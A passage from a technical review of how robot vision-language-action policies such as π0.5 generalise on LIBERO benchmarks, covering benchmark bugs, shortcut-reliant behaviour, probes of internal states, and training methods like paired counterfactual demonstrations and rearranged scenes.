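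π0.5 performed the new task in more than half of the Spatial rollouts, so the claim that it almost never does so in a familiar scene is wrong. It still does much worse on new tasks than on the ones it trained on, where its standard score is about 97%. Its 10% on the Object suite is close to the near-zero scores in Fei and colleagues' goal-replacement test, which used other models. The robot may score low on a new task because it ignored the instruction, or because it understood the instruction but needed a movement that the demonstrations never showed.

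Because of the same bug, a policy that took its instructions from the file names never received LIBERO-PRO's paraphrases. Its high score on reworded instructions would then just be its score on the original benchmark. The conclusion was still right, since π0.5 scored about 96% when it did receive the paraphrases.

### Moved objects after the corrections

The instruction stays the same when objects swap places, so the bug could not have caused the low position scores. In *Faster and Better?*, fixing LIBERO-PRO's bugs raised π0.5's position scores slightly on Object, from 16.8% to 18.6%, and on Spatial, from 46.4% to 51.4%. The Goal score stayed at 34.0%.

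The Spatial result is much higher than the 20% on the leaderboard and close to the 55% that Chen, Hou and colleagues measured in the swap tests described earlier. The leaderboard may therefore understate how well π0.5 copes with swapped objects in that suite. The cause of the difference is unclear, but π0.5 scored far lower in every measurement than it did on the original layouts, and all of its Object scores were below 25%.

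LIBERO-PRO's scores for changed surroundings are harder to trust, because in some of these tasks the software loads the new scene with object positions saved from the old one. *Faster and Better?* describes objects that start in mid-air, fall, and bounce off the table before the robot can reach them, so failures on such tasks can't be used to judge the policy.

### Stray text in the instructions

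LIBERO-Plus also takes its instructions from file names, but its file names include each variant's settings. A robot that should put alphabet soup in a basket may receive the instruction followed by "view 0 0 100 2 4 initstate 0". Clémente and colleagues found such text in 8,493 of the 10,030 variants, which is every variant except those meant to test wording. Variants meant to test a new camera angle therefore also garbled the instruction.

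They removed the text and tested the policies again.

| Policy | With stray text | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 51.5% | 70.8% |
| LeapBot-WA | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| π0.5 | 84.3% | 85.7% |
| La-JEPA (largest tested) | 84.1% | 88.0% |
| NowWAM | 86.2% | 86.2% |

The correction moves the team's own policy from behind NowWAM to first place, so the team had an interest in making it. But the fault is clear from the file names, and *Faster and Better?* reports it independently. In that study, π0.5's score on the Object suite with altered camera views rose from 84.3% to 92.4% when its instructions no longer contained the settings.

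La-JEPA's scores in the earlier table of seven changes appear to include the effect of the stray text, because their total matches the uncorrected score. They probably understate how well the policy handles most of those changes. Fast-WAM's score changed so much that the original was a poor measure of how well the policy handled anything except odd instructions. The main result for π0.5 hardly changes. The policy keeps most of its success under LIBERO-Plus's mixture of changes and loses most of it when objects swap places.

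### Other ways to get the score wrong

A policy can also fail the unchanged benchmark because someone connected it incorrectly. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *vla-eval*, wrote common software for running policies on many benchmarks and checked its results against published scores. X-VLA's success on LIBERO fell from 97.8% to 42% when the software took the arm's current position, which X-VLA expects as input, from the wrong source. OpenVLA-OFT's success on Long fell from 95% to 56% when the software converted rotations by a different convention from the one the policy had learned. Success was 0% when the software treated relative movements as absolute positions, or the reverse.

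After the researchers corrected such settings, all six policies they tested on LIBERO scored within about two points of their published results. The high scores on the original benchmark are therefore real, whether or not they reflect an ability to adapt.

The simulator's version also affects scores. LIBERO doesn't specify which one to use, and newer versions draw the scene slightly differently. *Faster and Better?* found that on one task that involves picking up a bowl, π0.5 succeeded 88% of the time in an older version and 62% in a newer one. It also found that many simulated objects are far too light. Raising a mug's mass from 31 to 300 grams reduced π0.5's success at putting it in a microwave from 94% to 60%.

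Errors can also make a policy look better than it is. In one task from RoboCasa, a benchmark set in simulated kitchens, the robot has to carry drinkware from one counter to another, but sometimes both are the same counter, so the task is complete before the robot moves. Removing these cases lowered π0.5's score from 20% to 0%. In RoboTwin, a benchmark for robots with two arms, one policy was supposed to pick up a bottle and throw it away, but it knocked the bottle off the table instead. The bottle then rolled into the area where the simulator counts a success.

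Testers can guard against setup errors by running the policy on the unchanged tasks with the same software. Singh and Kanjilal did this for π0.5, which solved all 200, so a badly connected policy is unlikely to explain their displacement results. This check would have caught X-VLA's wrong position reading, but not the old instructions in LIBERO-PRO, because the file name gives the right instruction on the original tasks. To find that bug, testers need to record what the policy receives. It also helps to show that some policy can solve the changed tasks. With the correct instructions, Singh and Kanjilal's own policy solved 96% of the changed tasks in the Object suite.

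### Disturbances that leave the goal alone

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tests seven policies under 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. The disturbances include blurred images, confusing additions to the instruction, false readings of the arm's position and delayed movements. The policies succeeded in 79% to 97% of undisturbed rollouts and 40% to 63% of disturbed ones. π0.5 did best in both conditions, falling from 97% to 63%.

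The robot's goal never changes in these tests, so they measure how well a policy copes with faults, not whether it would choose a different object. Some failures aren't evidence of a shortcut. Blocking part of the camera's view was the most damaging disturbance, and it can hide information that the intended solution needs. The study also stops every attempt after 220 steps, although researchers usually allow 520 for the Long suite. A disturbance that only slows a robot down may therefore count as a failure.

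When the researchers added distracting content to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT kept less than 1% of its normal success, even at the mildest strength. Five other policies kept 60% or more. Yet in the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the normal one. It can evidently succeed without the instruction in some scenes, but it does not ignore language entirely, since distracting text would not affect a policy that did.

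In *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to make reuse more flexible. Their method stores a policy's internal states from successful rollouts, combines pieces of them for the current task and adjusts the result to what the robot now sees. The policy reuses its earlier reasoning rather than its earlier movements, so it doesn't have to repeat a path that worked before. It scored 77.3% on LIBERO-Plus, 4.1 points more than a comparable policy without the memory.

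### General models that control robots

The policies described so far learned mostly by imitating demonstrations. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested general vision-language models instead. At each step, the model receives the camera images and the arm's position, reasons in words, and gives the gripper's next position. Ordinary control software then moves the arm there.

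OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 80.6% of standard LIBERO rollouts at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 76.2%. At medium settings, both scored just under 50%. π0.5 scored 97%, but it had trained on demonstrations of every task, while the general models had to work out the movements from the images and the instruction.

Tang and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, by trial and error in the simulator. The training used no demonstrations and gave a reward only when the model completed a task. Its success rate on LIBERO rose from 1.6% to 74.4%. They then compared the trained model with π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO.

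| Test | Qwen3.8-27B after training | π0.5, as Tang and colleagues report it | π0.5 with the right instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 74.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Positions swapped | 57.5% | 20.8% | – |
| Task changed | 57.4% | 0.75% | about 26% |

The comparison uses the leaderboard's old task score for π0.5. With the re-measured score of 26%, Qwen's lead on changed tasks shrinks from 57 points to about 31. Its average lead across all four kinds of change shrinks from 8.8 points to about 2.5, and could disappear if π0.5's position scores are also too low. But that average includes changes of appearance and wording, which don't require a new movement and on which π0.5 does better. Qwen still has a clear lead on changes of position and task, which do require a new movement, even though it scored lower than π0.5 on the original benchmark. Its own score fell by only 17 points on each.

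It is less certain why the trained model adapts better. Tang and colleagues suggest that it may be because the model reasons about the task instead of imitating demonstrations. But the two systems also differ in size, initial training and how they control the arm, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Reasoning does matter to the trained model's success. At a low setting, it produced less than a third as much reasoning and its score on standard LIBERO fell to 21.9%.

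The skill also carried over outside LIBERO's simulator. After further training on two tasks from another simulator, the model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot it had never controlled. The untrained model succeeded in none. The trials covered only the same two kinds of task, picking up an object and pushing blocks into a row, so they are better evidence that the skill transfers to a new robot than that it extends to new tasks. The model is also slow, taking about four seconds to reason before each movement even on very fast hardware.

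A language model can write a robot's program in advance instead of reasoning before every movement. In ASPIRE, a 2026 system described by Singh and Kanjilal, the model also tests the program on practice layouts and corrects it. With its strongest model, ASPIRE reportedly succeeded almost every time on LIBERO-PRO's swapped positions and changed tasks. The scores aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard's, because ASPIRE was tested on different layouts and its programs can use depth measurements and software that outlines each object, which the leaderboard policies did not have. In one comparison on the Goal suite, the two most successful models took about an hour and cost $12 to $18 to produce the program for each task.

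## How can researchers tell what an agent is relying on?

When two objects swap places, π0.5 completes fewer than a quarter of the tasks in LIBERO's Object suite. The score doesn't show whether the arm returned to the old spot, picked up the wrong object or moved aimlessly. These failures have different causes, so researchers also look at what the agent did and, sometimes, at what happened inside its network.

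### Comparing movements with the demonstrations

Chen and colleagues changed the scene or the instruction in LIBERO tasks and recorded 381 rollouts of π0.5. An annotator compared each rollout with what the robot did in the original task, what the changed task required, and what people had demonstrated in other tasks.

| What the robot did | Rollouts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the original task, exactly or roughly | 200 | 52% |
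| Carried out another demonstrated task | 59 | 15% |
| Combined parts of several tasks | 5 | 1% |
| Did what the changed task required, exactly or roughly | 101 | 27% |
| Collapsed, with no coherent movement | 16 | 4% |

In total, 69% of the rollouts followed a familiar behaviour and only 4% collapsed. In most failures, therefore, the model competently performed the wrong task. The researchers ran the same tests on GR00T-N1.7, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia. It followed a familiar behaviour in 73% of rollouts, did what the changed task required in 14% and collapsed in 13%.

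The 69% figure depends on which changes the researchers chose to test. In 90 of the rollouts, they either moved the target by 10 cm or reworded the description of its location, so the familiar behaviour could still be right. Without those rollouts, the share rises to 87%.

Results for particular changes are more informative. When the instruction gave a new destination in the Spatial suite, π0.5 went to the original one in all 30 rollouts. When the researchers changed several parts of an instruction in the Goal suite, π0.5 carried out a different demonstrated task in 21 of 30 rollouts, so the instruction affected its choice but led it to the wrong task.

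These labels involve judgement, so a second annotator independently labelled 117 of the rollouts. The two agreed in 91% of cases on whether a rollout followed a familiar behaviour. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because both used the label "familiar" often. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Here κ was 0.78, which implies a p_e of about 0.58. On the seven detailed labels that the annotators used, which also separated exact from rough matches, agreement fell to 74% and κ to 0.61. The overall split is therefore more reliable than the finer distinctions.

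The researchers also had a program find the most similar demonstration for each Goal rollout that the annotator had labelled as familiar. In 87 of 99 cases, the program's match was from the task the annotator had named. This can't confirm that the rollouts were familiar, because the program always finds a nearest demonstration, even if the robot is doing something new.

Showing that an agent reproduces its training data isn't enough to show that it relies on a shortcut. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) examines policies that generate movements by gradually removing random noise. When researchers replaced the camera images with pictures of cats and dogs, such a policy still produced a sequence of movements from its training data. The paper hypothesizes that the policy finds the most similar training picture and recalls the movements that went with it. The paper describes this as beneficial,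 and it can be if the recalled movements suit the current scene. The test can't show how well the policy chooses among its stored movements, because no movement is correct for a picture of a cat.

### Making rival explanations predict different movements

If two objects swap places and the arm picks up the wrong one, it may have repeated stored coordinates, or it may have used its camera to find whatever was in the target's usual place. Both would produce the same grasp. Chen and colleagues distinguished between them using the nine rollouts described earlier that combined a swap with a 10 cm shift.

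| Explanation | Where the arm should go |
|---|---|
| It repeats stored coordinates | The usual place, now empty |
| It looks for the named object | The named object's new place |
| It looks for whatever stands near the usual place | The wrong object, 10 cm from the usual place |

The arm went for the displaced wrong object every time, which fits only the third explanation. Nine rollouts show that this behaviour occurs, but not how regular it is. A policy that behaved this way only 75% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of doing so in all nine. The probe also can't show whether the policy uses language, because the instruction never changed. The evidence that it does comes from the Goal rollouts in which a new instruction made the robot switch tasks.

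Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, attribute more of the problem to vision. They gave robots new but feasible instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes and recorded how often the gripper touched the requested object and how often it touched the object from the original training task. π0.5 touched the requested object in 31% of rollouts and the training object in 66%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the rates were 5% and 84%. The low success rates, 13% and 0.4%, would not have shown that the robots touched the training object more often than the requested one.

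In some scenes, the researchers then removed the training object. Average success on the new instructions across three models rose from 20% to 40%. The arm had apparently been going to the training object instead of following the new instructions. But removing any object makes a scene less cluttered, so a stronger test would compare this result with the effect of removing an unrelated object.

Researchers can also remove the instruction, which shows how much a policy can do from the images alone. Without an instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 57% of rollouts on the Object suite in Fang and colleagues' test, but Grant, Zhao and Wang measured only 32% in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026). Grant and colleagues used a single starting layout for each task, which may explain some of the difference. An empty instruction is also an unfamiliar input, so a lower score could reflect that unfamiliarity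 as well as the missing information.

π0.5 seems to rely on the scene in some tasks and on the instruction in others. In Chen and colleagues' Spatial and Long tests, where the scene normally identifies the task, 111 of the 125 familiar rollouts repeated the original task. In Goal, where ten tasks share a scene, 44 of the 99 familiar rollouts carried out a different task. The policy may use the scene when the scene alone identifies the task, and otherwise use the instruction to choose.

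### Reading internal states

π0.5 has one part that processes the images and the instruction, and another that generates movements. The first part stores its results as lists of numbers, which the second part consults at every step. Chen and colleagues examined whether these stored results already indicated which task the robot would carry out.

They took 45 Goal rollouts in which a changed instruction had led the robot to carry out another demonstrated task. For each one, they did the following:

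1. They computed the stored results for the scene and the changed instruction.
2. They computed the stored results for the same scene with each of the ten training instructions.
3. They ranked the ten training instructions by how similar their results were to those for the changed instruction.

The task the robot actually carried out ranked first in 34 of the 45 cases and in the top three in 43. Random guessing would put it first in 4 or 5 cases. Ranking the instructions by the words they shared with the changed instruction put it first in 22 cases, so the internal state contained information beyond the surface wording. But counting shared words is a crude comparison because it misses synonyms, and a better measure of the instructions' meaning might have reduced the gap.

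This worked only when the scene stayed the same. When the researchers mixed scenes, the executed task ranked first in only 7 cases, probably because the differences between pictures outweighed those between instructions.

Such a readout shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. For example, Grant and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the type of instruction, such as normal or empty, from a model's internal states. The classifiers were over 99% accurate for all five language-using models in the study. Yet the behaviour of one of these models, OpenVLA-OFT, hardly changed when the instruction was empty, and it still succeeded in 96% of Object rollouts.

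### Replacing internal states

Researchers can test whether an internal state affects a robot's behaviour by replacing that state and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Chen and colleagues did this with pairs of Object tasks in which the scene for one task also contained the target of the other. While π0.5 attempted the first task, they repeatedly replaced its stored results with those computed at the start of the second task. They tested all 50 possible pairs, four times each.

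The arm ended up nearer the second task's target in 109 of 200 rollouts. This never happened in 200 control rollouts, in which the researchers left the stored results for the original task in place. A similar intervention redirected GR00T-N1.7 in 121 of 200 rollouts, and in none of the controls. The internal state therefore influences where the arm goes.

The intervention sent the arm towards an object, but the robot never completed the second task, and its success on the original task fell from 200 out of 200 to zero. The inserted state came from a single moment in a different scene, so the policy could no longer update it from the camera.

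The controls show what happens with the normal state, but not how often an arbitrary wrong state would send the arm towards the other object. In addition, 25 pairs redirected π0.5 in all four rollouts and 21 in none, so the evidence is closer to 50 separate observations than to 200.

This intervention replaced the picture and the instruction together. In another test, Chen and colleagues kept the scene fixed and replaced only the part of the state that came from the instruction, by recomputing the stored results with a different instruction. They measured how closely the change in the robot's planned movement matched each task's demonstrations, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The match was 0.44 for the inserted task and averaged 0.18 for the others. This test isolates the instruction's effect, but only on a single planned movement, not a whole rollout.

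Grant and colleagues recorded activity in the part of π0.5 that generates movements while a real arm performed one task, then inserted the recording while the arm attempted another. The arm performed the recorded task in 26 of 26 rollouts for one pairing of tasks and 18 of 26 for the reverse. As a control, they made random changes of the same size to the activity, and the arm performed the recorded task in only 0 of 25 and 1 of 23 rollouts. The effect therefore came from the content of the recording and not just from disturbing the activity.

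They then moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. With the recording inserted, the arm went to the old position in all 50 rollouts, sometimes closing on empty air. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy has movement programs tied to fixed coordinates. This conclusion seems to contradict the nine rollouts in which π0.5 tracked a displaced object.

The inserted recording itself may have sent the arm to the object's old position. Without it, the arm went to the new position. The recording came from late in the network's computation, after the policy had processed the object's location, so replaying it would send the arm to the old position even if the policy normally found objects by sight. The experiment shows that these late states encode a position, but not that the policy memorised the position during training.

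The size of such effects can also depend on how researchers measure them. Grant and colleagues' main measure was how often the robot's commanded movement resembled the recorded task more than the current one, excluding near-ties. By this measure, GR00T N1.5 followed the recording 57% of the time, compared with 7% when measured by the arm's velocity.

### Looking beyond the average

Researchers can also learn about an agent from existing results by checking which features of a task are associated with success. Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022) did this in *Not a Number* for the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition in which agents attempted tasks in a simulated arena, based on experiments with animals. They analysed 68 agents on 99 of the simplest tasks, where the agent only had to reach a reward in an open space.

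Researchers recorded the reward's size, its distance, and whether it was in front of the agent or behind it, all of which should affect difficulty. They also recorded its colour and whether it was on the left or right, which should not matter. Then they compared each agent's success across these features.

Two agents, Sparklemotion and Juohmaru, had similar average scores. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close, as one would expect from an agent that looks for the reward but has trouble seeing or reaching it from far away. Sparklemotion's success was not clearly related to the reward's size or distance. It did much better when the reward was on one side than on the other, which could be a sign of a shortcut, such as always turning the same way first. The paper's main text and appendix report different sides as the better one.

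An average score also depends on the mix of tasks. An agent that succeeds in 50 of 100 tasks scores 50%. If testers add 1,000 easy tasks with the reward straight ahead and the agent solves them all, its score rises to 1,050 / 1,100, or about 95%, even though the agent is no better than before.

Burnell and colleagues tested whether the features helped predict success on results they had set aside. Predictions from each agent's average success rate were wrong 33.6% of the time. A model that also used the reward's size, distance and position in front or behind was wrong 20.6% of the time. Adding colour and side reduced the error only slightly, to 19.7%, which suggests few agents depended strongly on them.

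This method can find only the features that someone thought to record, and it can confuse features that tend to occur together. In these tasks, rewards behind the agent also tended to be farther away (correlation 0.66), so an agent that had trouble turning around could appear to have trouble with distance. Testers can avoid this by varying one feature at a time, as Singh and Kanjilal did when they moved a robot's target in steps along one axis.

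### Checking what the agent expects

An agent can succeed without being able to predict the effects of its actions. *PhysMem* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that always pushes a ball slowly. The robot may do reasonably well without knowing how the ball behaves at higher speeds. The paper's system therefore compares outcomes with what its rules predict.

In PhysMem, a vision-language model chooses actions, and ordinary control software carries them out. The system proposes physical rules based on its experience, checks them against later outcomes and keeps the ones that hold up. After each action, it computes a score called *resonance*:

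ρ = rules consistent with the outcome / rules in use

If the model is using five rules and the outcome agrees with four of them, ρ is 0.8. Li and colleagues tested the system on packing irregular parts, pushing a ball past obstacles and stacking stones. In all three tasks, ρ rose from about 0.2 in the first attempts to about 0.9 by the tenth.

In the stacking task, a later trial exposed a misleading cue. After three fairly successful towers, the system proposed always using the largest stone as the base, whatever its surface. Then the largest stone had a smooth painted surface, and the next stone slid off. The largest stones in the earlier towers had also happened to have high friction, so size had correlated with success without being enough to cause it.

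Later outcomes refuted 87 of the 281 rules the system proposed across all its tasks. Checking the rules also raised the success rate from 64% to 76% in a simulated task that involved inserting four or five bricks in the right order.

An agent can have a high ρ and still rely on a shortcut. The robot that always reaches to the same mark can use the rule "reaching to the mark picks up the cup" to predict every outcome correctly until someone moves the cup. A robot that always pushes slowly could also predict that the ball will roll only a short way. Accurate predictions are evidence of broader understanding only if they cover situations where a shortcut would predict something else.

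When Li and colleagues replaced the soccer ball with other kinds of ball, the rules the robot had learned from the soccer ball did not improve its success rate by themselves. It succeeded in 1 of 10 trials both with those rules and without any. When it had the old rules and could also learn new ones, it succeeded in 4 of 10.

The written rules may also differ from what determines the model's choices. Li and colleagues attributed a quarter of the 24 failures they examined on the brick task to the model ignoring or misapplying a correct rule. Checking the rules' predictions can't detect that problem unless researchers also check whether the model acts on the rules.

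### Working backwards from a pattern of results

Suppose a robot has learned from demonstrations of two tasks: putting a cup in a box and putting a bowl in a drawer. The objects always start in the same places. Testers run six policies on the cup task, first in its original form and then with one change at a time. Repainting the cup is a nuisance change. The counterfactual changes are moving the cup 10 cm, swapping it with the bowl, and giving an instruction that doesn't appear in the demonstrations, "put the bowl in the box". The table gives invented success rates in per cent.

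| Policy | Unchanged | Cup repainted | Cup moved | Objects swapped | New instruction | Usual error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 97 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Reaches to the cup's old place, even if it is empty | It repeats a fixed movement |
| B | 98 | 96 | 93 | 4 | 3 | Takes whatever is near the cup's old place | It adjusts its reach by sight but chooses the object by place |
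| C | 98 | 96 | 94 | 91 | 2 | Puts the bowl in the drawer | It finds the objects, but the instruction triggers a familiar task |
| D | 98 | 21 | 92 | 90 | 88 | Passes over the repainted cup | It recognises the cup by its colour |
| E | 60 | 58 | 57 | 55 | 53 | Reaches the right object but drops it | It adapts but is clumsy |
| F | 97 | 96 | 94 | 92 | 90 | No regular error | It follows the intended solution, at least for these changes |

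Policies B and E have nearly the same average, 59% and 57%, but B has to learn to choose the right object, while E has to learn to hold on to it.

The error a policy usually makes matters because a score near zero can have several causes. If policy C had reached for the right bowl and then stopped, it might have identified the right task but never learned the movement. Instead, it usually put the bowl in the drawer, which is better evidence that it selected the wrong task. Researchers could check whether its internal state resembled the one for the drawer task, and could replace that state to test whether it affected the movement.

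If every policy scores zero on a new instruction, the test itself may be at fault. To check that LIBERO-PRO's changed Object tasks could be solved, Chen and colleagues ran a simple program that knows the exact positions of the objects. It solved 90 of 100, while π0.5 solved 11%.

The testers can also check the explanation for policy D by painting the bowl in the cup's old colour. If the explanation is right, the arm should go for the bowl. Policy F needs further tests too, because it may rely on something that none of these changes affected. For example, if the box has always stood on the right, the testers should move it to the left.

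## Can different training data remove a shortcut?

Adding more demonstrations of the same kind leaves a shortcut in place, but more varied demonstrations could remove it. For example, if a cup is on the left in half of the recordings and on the right in the rest, a robot that always reaches to the same spot matches only half of them. A policy trained on these recordings might learn to look for the cup, or it might just memorize more arrangements.

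### Two scenes for every instruction

Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on pairs of demonstrations, a method they call Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT). Both halves of a pair have the same instruction ℓ, but their scenes s and s′ require different movements a and a′, so the instruction alone can't determine the movement. For LIBERO, the researchers built the pairs from existing demonstrations:

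1. Mirror the scene, shift some of its objects, or do both.
2. Transform the gripper's path in the same way.
3. Replay the new path in the simulator and record how the arm moves.
4. Keep the new demonstration only if the arm completes the task.

The replay is necessary because the robot's base stays where it was. The arm has to bend differently to reach the mirrored points, so mirroring the recorded commands might not work.

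Both halves of a pair go into the same training update. If L is the ordinary imitation loss, the pair contributes

L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′)

so an adjustment that helps with one scene at the expense of the other gains little.

The researchers also trained π0.5 on the enlarged data without keeping the pairs together, to separate the effect of the new scenes from the effect of pairing. The table shows success after objects swapped places, averaged over three training runs.

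| LIBERO suite | Original demonstrations | New scenes added | New scenes, trained in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 52.7% | 72.1% | 74.4% |
| Object | 38.3% | 71.1% | 70.8% |
| Goal | 41.3% | 51.8% | 55.5% |
| Long | 12.7% | 29.5% | 34.7% |
| Average | 36% | 56% | 59% |

The new scenes account for most of the rise from 36% to 59%. Pairing helped most on Long, where it added 5 points, but repeated runs of the same method varied by about that much. On changed tasks, success rose from 21% to 28% with pairing and to 30% without it.

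The best evidence for pairing comes from CALVIN, another simulated benchmark. Its training scenes have the same drawer, switch and button in different places, so suitable pairs already exist in the data. After training on these pairs together, with no new demonstrations, π0.5 completed five tasks in a row in 76% of test sequences, up from 58%. Each figure comes from one training run.

They also guided a real arm by hand through demonstrations of putting objects in a box. One policy trained on 400 demonstrations in a single layout. Two others trained on 100 demonstrations in each of four layouts, the original and three mirrored versions. The testers then put the objects and the box in positions that none of the layouts contained. The first policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials. The policies trained on four layouts succeeded in 30 without pairing and 35 with it, a difference that could easily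 be due to chance. In the original layout, the first policy succeeded in all 40 trials and the other two in 37 each. A policy that had only stored four layouts would probably have failed in most of the new ones, so these two must have located the objects by sight.

### When the paired scenes look alike

An early version of ECT mirrored each scene from front to back. In Chen and colleagues' trial runs on the Object suite, it cut π0.5's success on the ordinary, unchanged tasks from 94% to 24%.

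The mirrored scenes required different movements, but the most prominent objects stayed in similar places in the camera picture. The training data therefore paired the same instruction and a similar picture with two different movements. The network could no longer rely on the instruction and had no clear visual cue to use instead. Mirroring from left to right kept ordinary success at 93%, and adding a shift to the front-to-back mirroring kept it at 97%.

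Useful pairs must therefore meet two conditions. The movement must be uncertain given the instruction alone, so H(a | ℓ) is large, but nearly certain given both the instruction and the scene, so H(a | s, ℓ) is close to zero. The front-to-back pairs met only the first condition.

Meeting both conditions was not enough in these trial runs. The versions that still succeeded on ordinary tasks solved only 1% to 8% of the tasks with swapped objects. The large improvement on the Object suite appeared in later runs, which trained on all four suites together.

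### What the policy learned to distinguish

π0.5 might have improved because some of the added layouts happened to resemble the test. To check this, Chen and colleagues measured how far the objects in each test layout were, on average, from their places in the most similar training layout. The median was 6 to 14 cm for the original demonstrations, depending on the suite, and 16 to 29 cm for the added ones. A policy that recalled the most similar stored layout would thus have had little reason to improve. This measure averages over all the objects in a scene, so a single object could still be close to a place it had occupied in training.

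The researchers also repeated the 381 behavioural tests that had shown π0.5 following familiar movements. After ECT, the share of rollouts with a familiar behaviour fell from 69% to 47%, and the share that did what the changed task required rose from 27% to 48%. ECT may not account for all of the improvement, because the two models differed in which parts of the network the researchers had trained.

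The improvement applied to new destinations but not to new objects. When an instruction in the Spatial suite gave a new destination, the original π0.5 completed the old placement in 29 of 30 rollouts, and the ECT version did so in 3. When the instruction named a new object, both versions still picked up the usual bowl. The policy learned to locate destinations because the training data as a whole showed them in different places, but it could keep picking up the same black bowl because every Spatial instruction named it.

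### Rearranging every scene

Singh and Kanjilal went further with RageVLA, a policy whose training scenes almost never keep LIBERO's original layout. In most of them, every object and piece of furniture has a random position and orientation. A program cuts each human demonstration into phases, such as grasping a cup and placing it in a box, and ties each phase to the object it concerns. It then carries the gripper's path to that object's new pose, meaning its position and orientation:

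new gripper pose = T̃ₒ Tₒ⁻¹ Tₑ

Here Tₑ is the gripper's pose in the original demonstration, Tₒ is the object's original pose and T̃ₒ is its new one. The product Tₒ⁻¹ Tₑ is the gripper's pose relative to the object, and multiplying by T̃ₒ gives the gripper the same pose relative to the moved object.

Suppose a cup stands at (20, 0) on the table, in centimetres, and the gripper is at (30, 0), 10 cm in front of the handle. The cup moves to (50, 40) and turns 90° anticlockwise. The gripper's offset from the cup turns with it, from (10, 0) to (0, 10), so the gripper goes to (50, 50) and is again 10 cm in front of the handle.

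The program joins the phases with simple movements, runs the result in the simulator and keeps it only if the task succeeds. This turned 6,500 human demonstrations into 132,610 training trajectories. Singh and Kanjilal also moved tasks to other rooms and table surfaces, and had a language model reword the instructions.

They also changed the policy's inputs. A small network finds the objects in the main camera's picture and gives the policy a list of their types, positions and orientations. It finds over 99% of them, with a typical error below 3 mm. The policy also receives a summary of the wrist camera's view and a compact encoding of the picture and the instruction.

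RageVLA averages 55% on LIBERO-PRO's position and task changes, compared with at most 11% for the earlier models on the leaderboard. The benchmark's instruction bug exaggerates this lead. The next table therefore uses the scores Chen and colleagues measured for the official π0.5 with the right instructions, and adds their paired ECT model.

| LIBERO suite | Swapped: π0.5 | Swapped: ECT | Swapped: RageVLA | New task: π0.5 | New task: ECT | New task: RageVLA |
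|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 47% | 74% | 53% | 53% | 22% | 51% |
| Object | 18% | 71% | 94% | 11% | 31% | 96% |
| Goal | 34% | 56% | 36% | 21% | 36% | 20% |
| Long | 9% | 35% | 51% | 17% | 23% | 42% |
| Average | 27% | 59% | 59% | 26% | 28% | 52% |

ECT and RageVLA do equally well on swapped objects, although ECT's π0.5 receives only camera images and has to locate the objects from them. RageVLA's advantage on new tasks comes from the Object and Long suites. In the Object suite, a new task mostly means putting a different grocery item in the basket, which is easy for a policy that has every item's location. In the Goal suite, where the robot may have to do something quite different in the same scene, RageVLA does no better than the official π0.5.

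RageVLA scores 96% on the unchanged benchmark, close to π0.5's score of about 97%. It does worse when objects change colour, texture or size. On those tests it averages 72%, and scores only 45% on Long, while π0.5 averages 96% on the leaderboard. Singh and Kanjilal had varied nearly everything except the objects' appearance.

### Giving the policy the wrong positions

A policy trained on so many layouts could in principle replay movements that happen to fit the test. To check, Singh and Kanjilal changed the inputs other than the camera images and ran 200 rollouts on the Object suite for each condition. When they shuffled the object list, each object kept its type but received another object's position and orientation.

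| Change to the inputs | Original layouts | Objects swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Object positions shuffled | 21.5% | 3% |
| Object list removed | 96.5% | 69% |
| Wrist-camera summary removed | 94% | 78% |

The result in the original layouts shows that the policy was not replaying a stored movement. Replay would have worked as well there as before, but success fell from 96.5% to 21.5% because the policy followed the false positions.

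Without the list, the policy still succeeded as often as before in the original layouts. Singh and Kanjilal explain that it can find the target from its remaining inputs. But it succeeded in only 69% of the swapped layouts, so it may retain some familiarity with the usual arrangement. About 30% of the attempts to create training scenes used smaller displacements from LIBERO's layouts, which would make that arrangement more common than others.

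Even when the target moved 28 cm, RageVLA succeeded in 87% of rollouts along one axis and 50% along the other, compared with 11% and 7% for π0.5. RageVLA had trained on rearranged versions of all 130 LIBERO tasks, and π0.5 on the original demonstrations from the four test suites.

Singh and Kanjilal changed the data and the inputs together, so these results don't show how much each contributed. They also trained each version of RageVLA only once, and only in simulation. The network that lists the objects was trained on the simulator's exact positions and recognises only LIBERO's objects, so a real robot would need another source for this information.

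### Is varied data enough on its own?

Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, give a reason to think the explicit positions matter. They trained policies to pick up one of five objects by name. SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, succeeded 90% of the time when each object stayed near its usual place. When the objects could be anywhere in a 35 by 50 cm area, SmolVLA's success rate was 1% and π0.5's was 6%, even with 100,000 demonstrations.

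That is weaker evidence against varied data than it seems. The 100,000 demonstrations contain 5 million recorded moments, but training used only 3.84 million (30,000 updates of 128 moments each), less than one full pass through the data. The researchers also kept π0.5's vision network fixed. With 10,000 demonstrations and only one object on the table, SmolVLA succeeded 15% of the time, so it had trouble finding or grasping objects even when it didn't have to choose between them.

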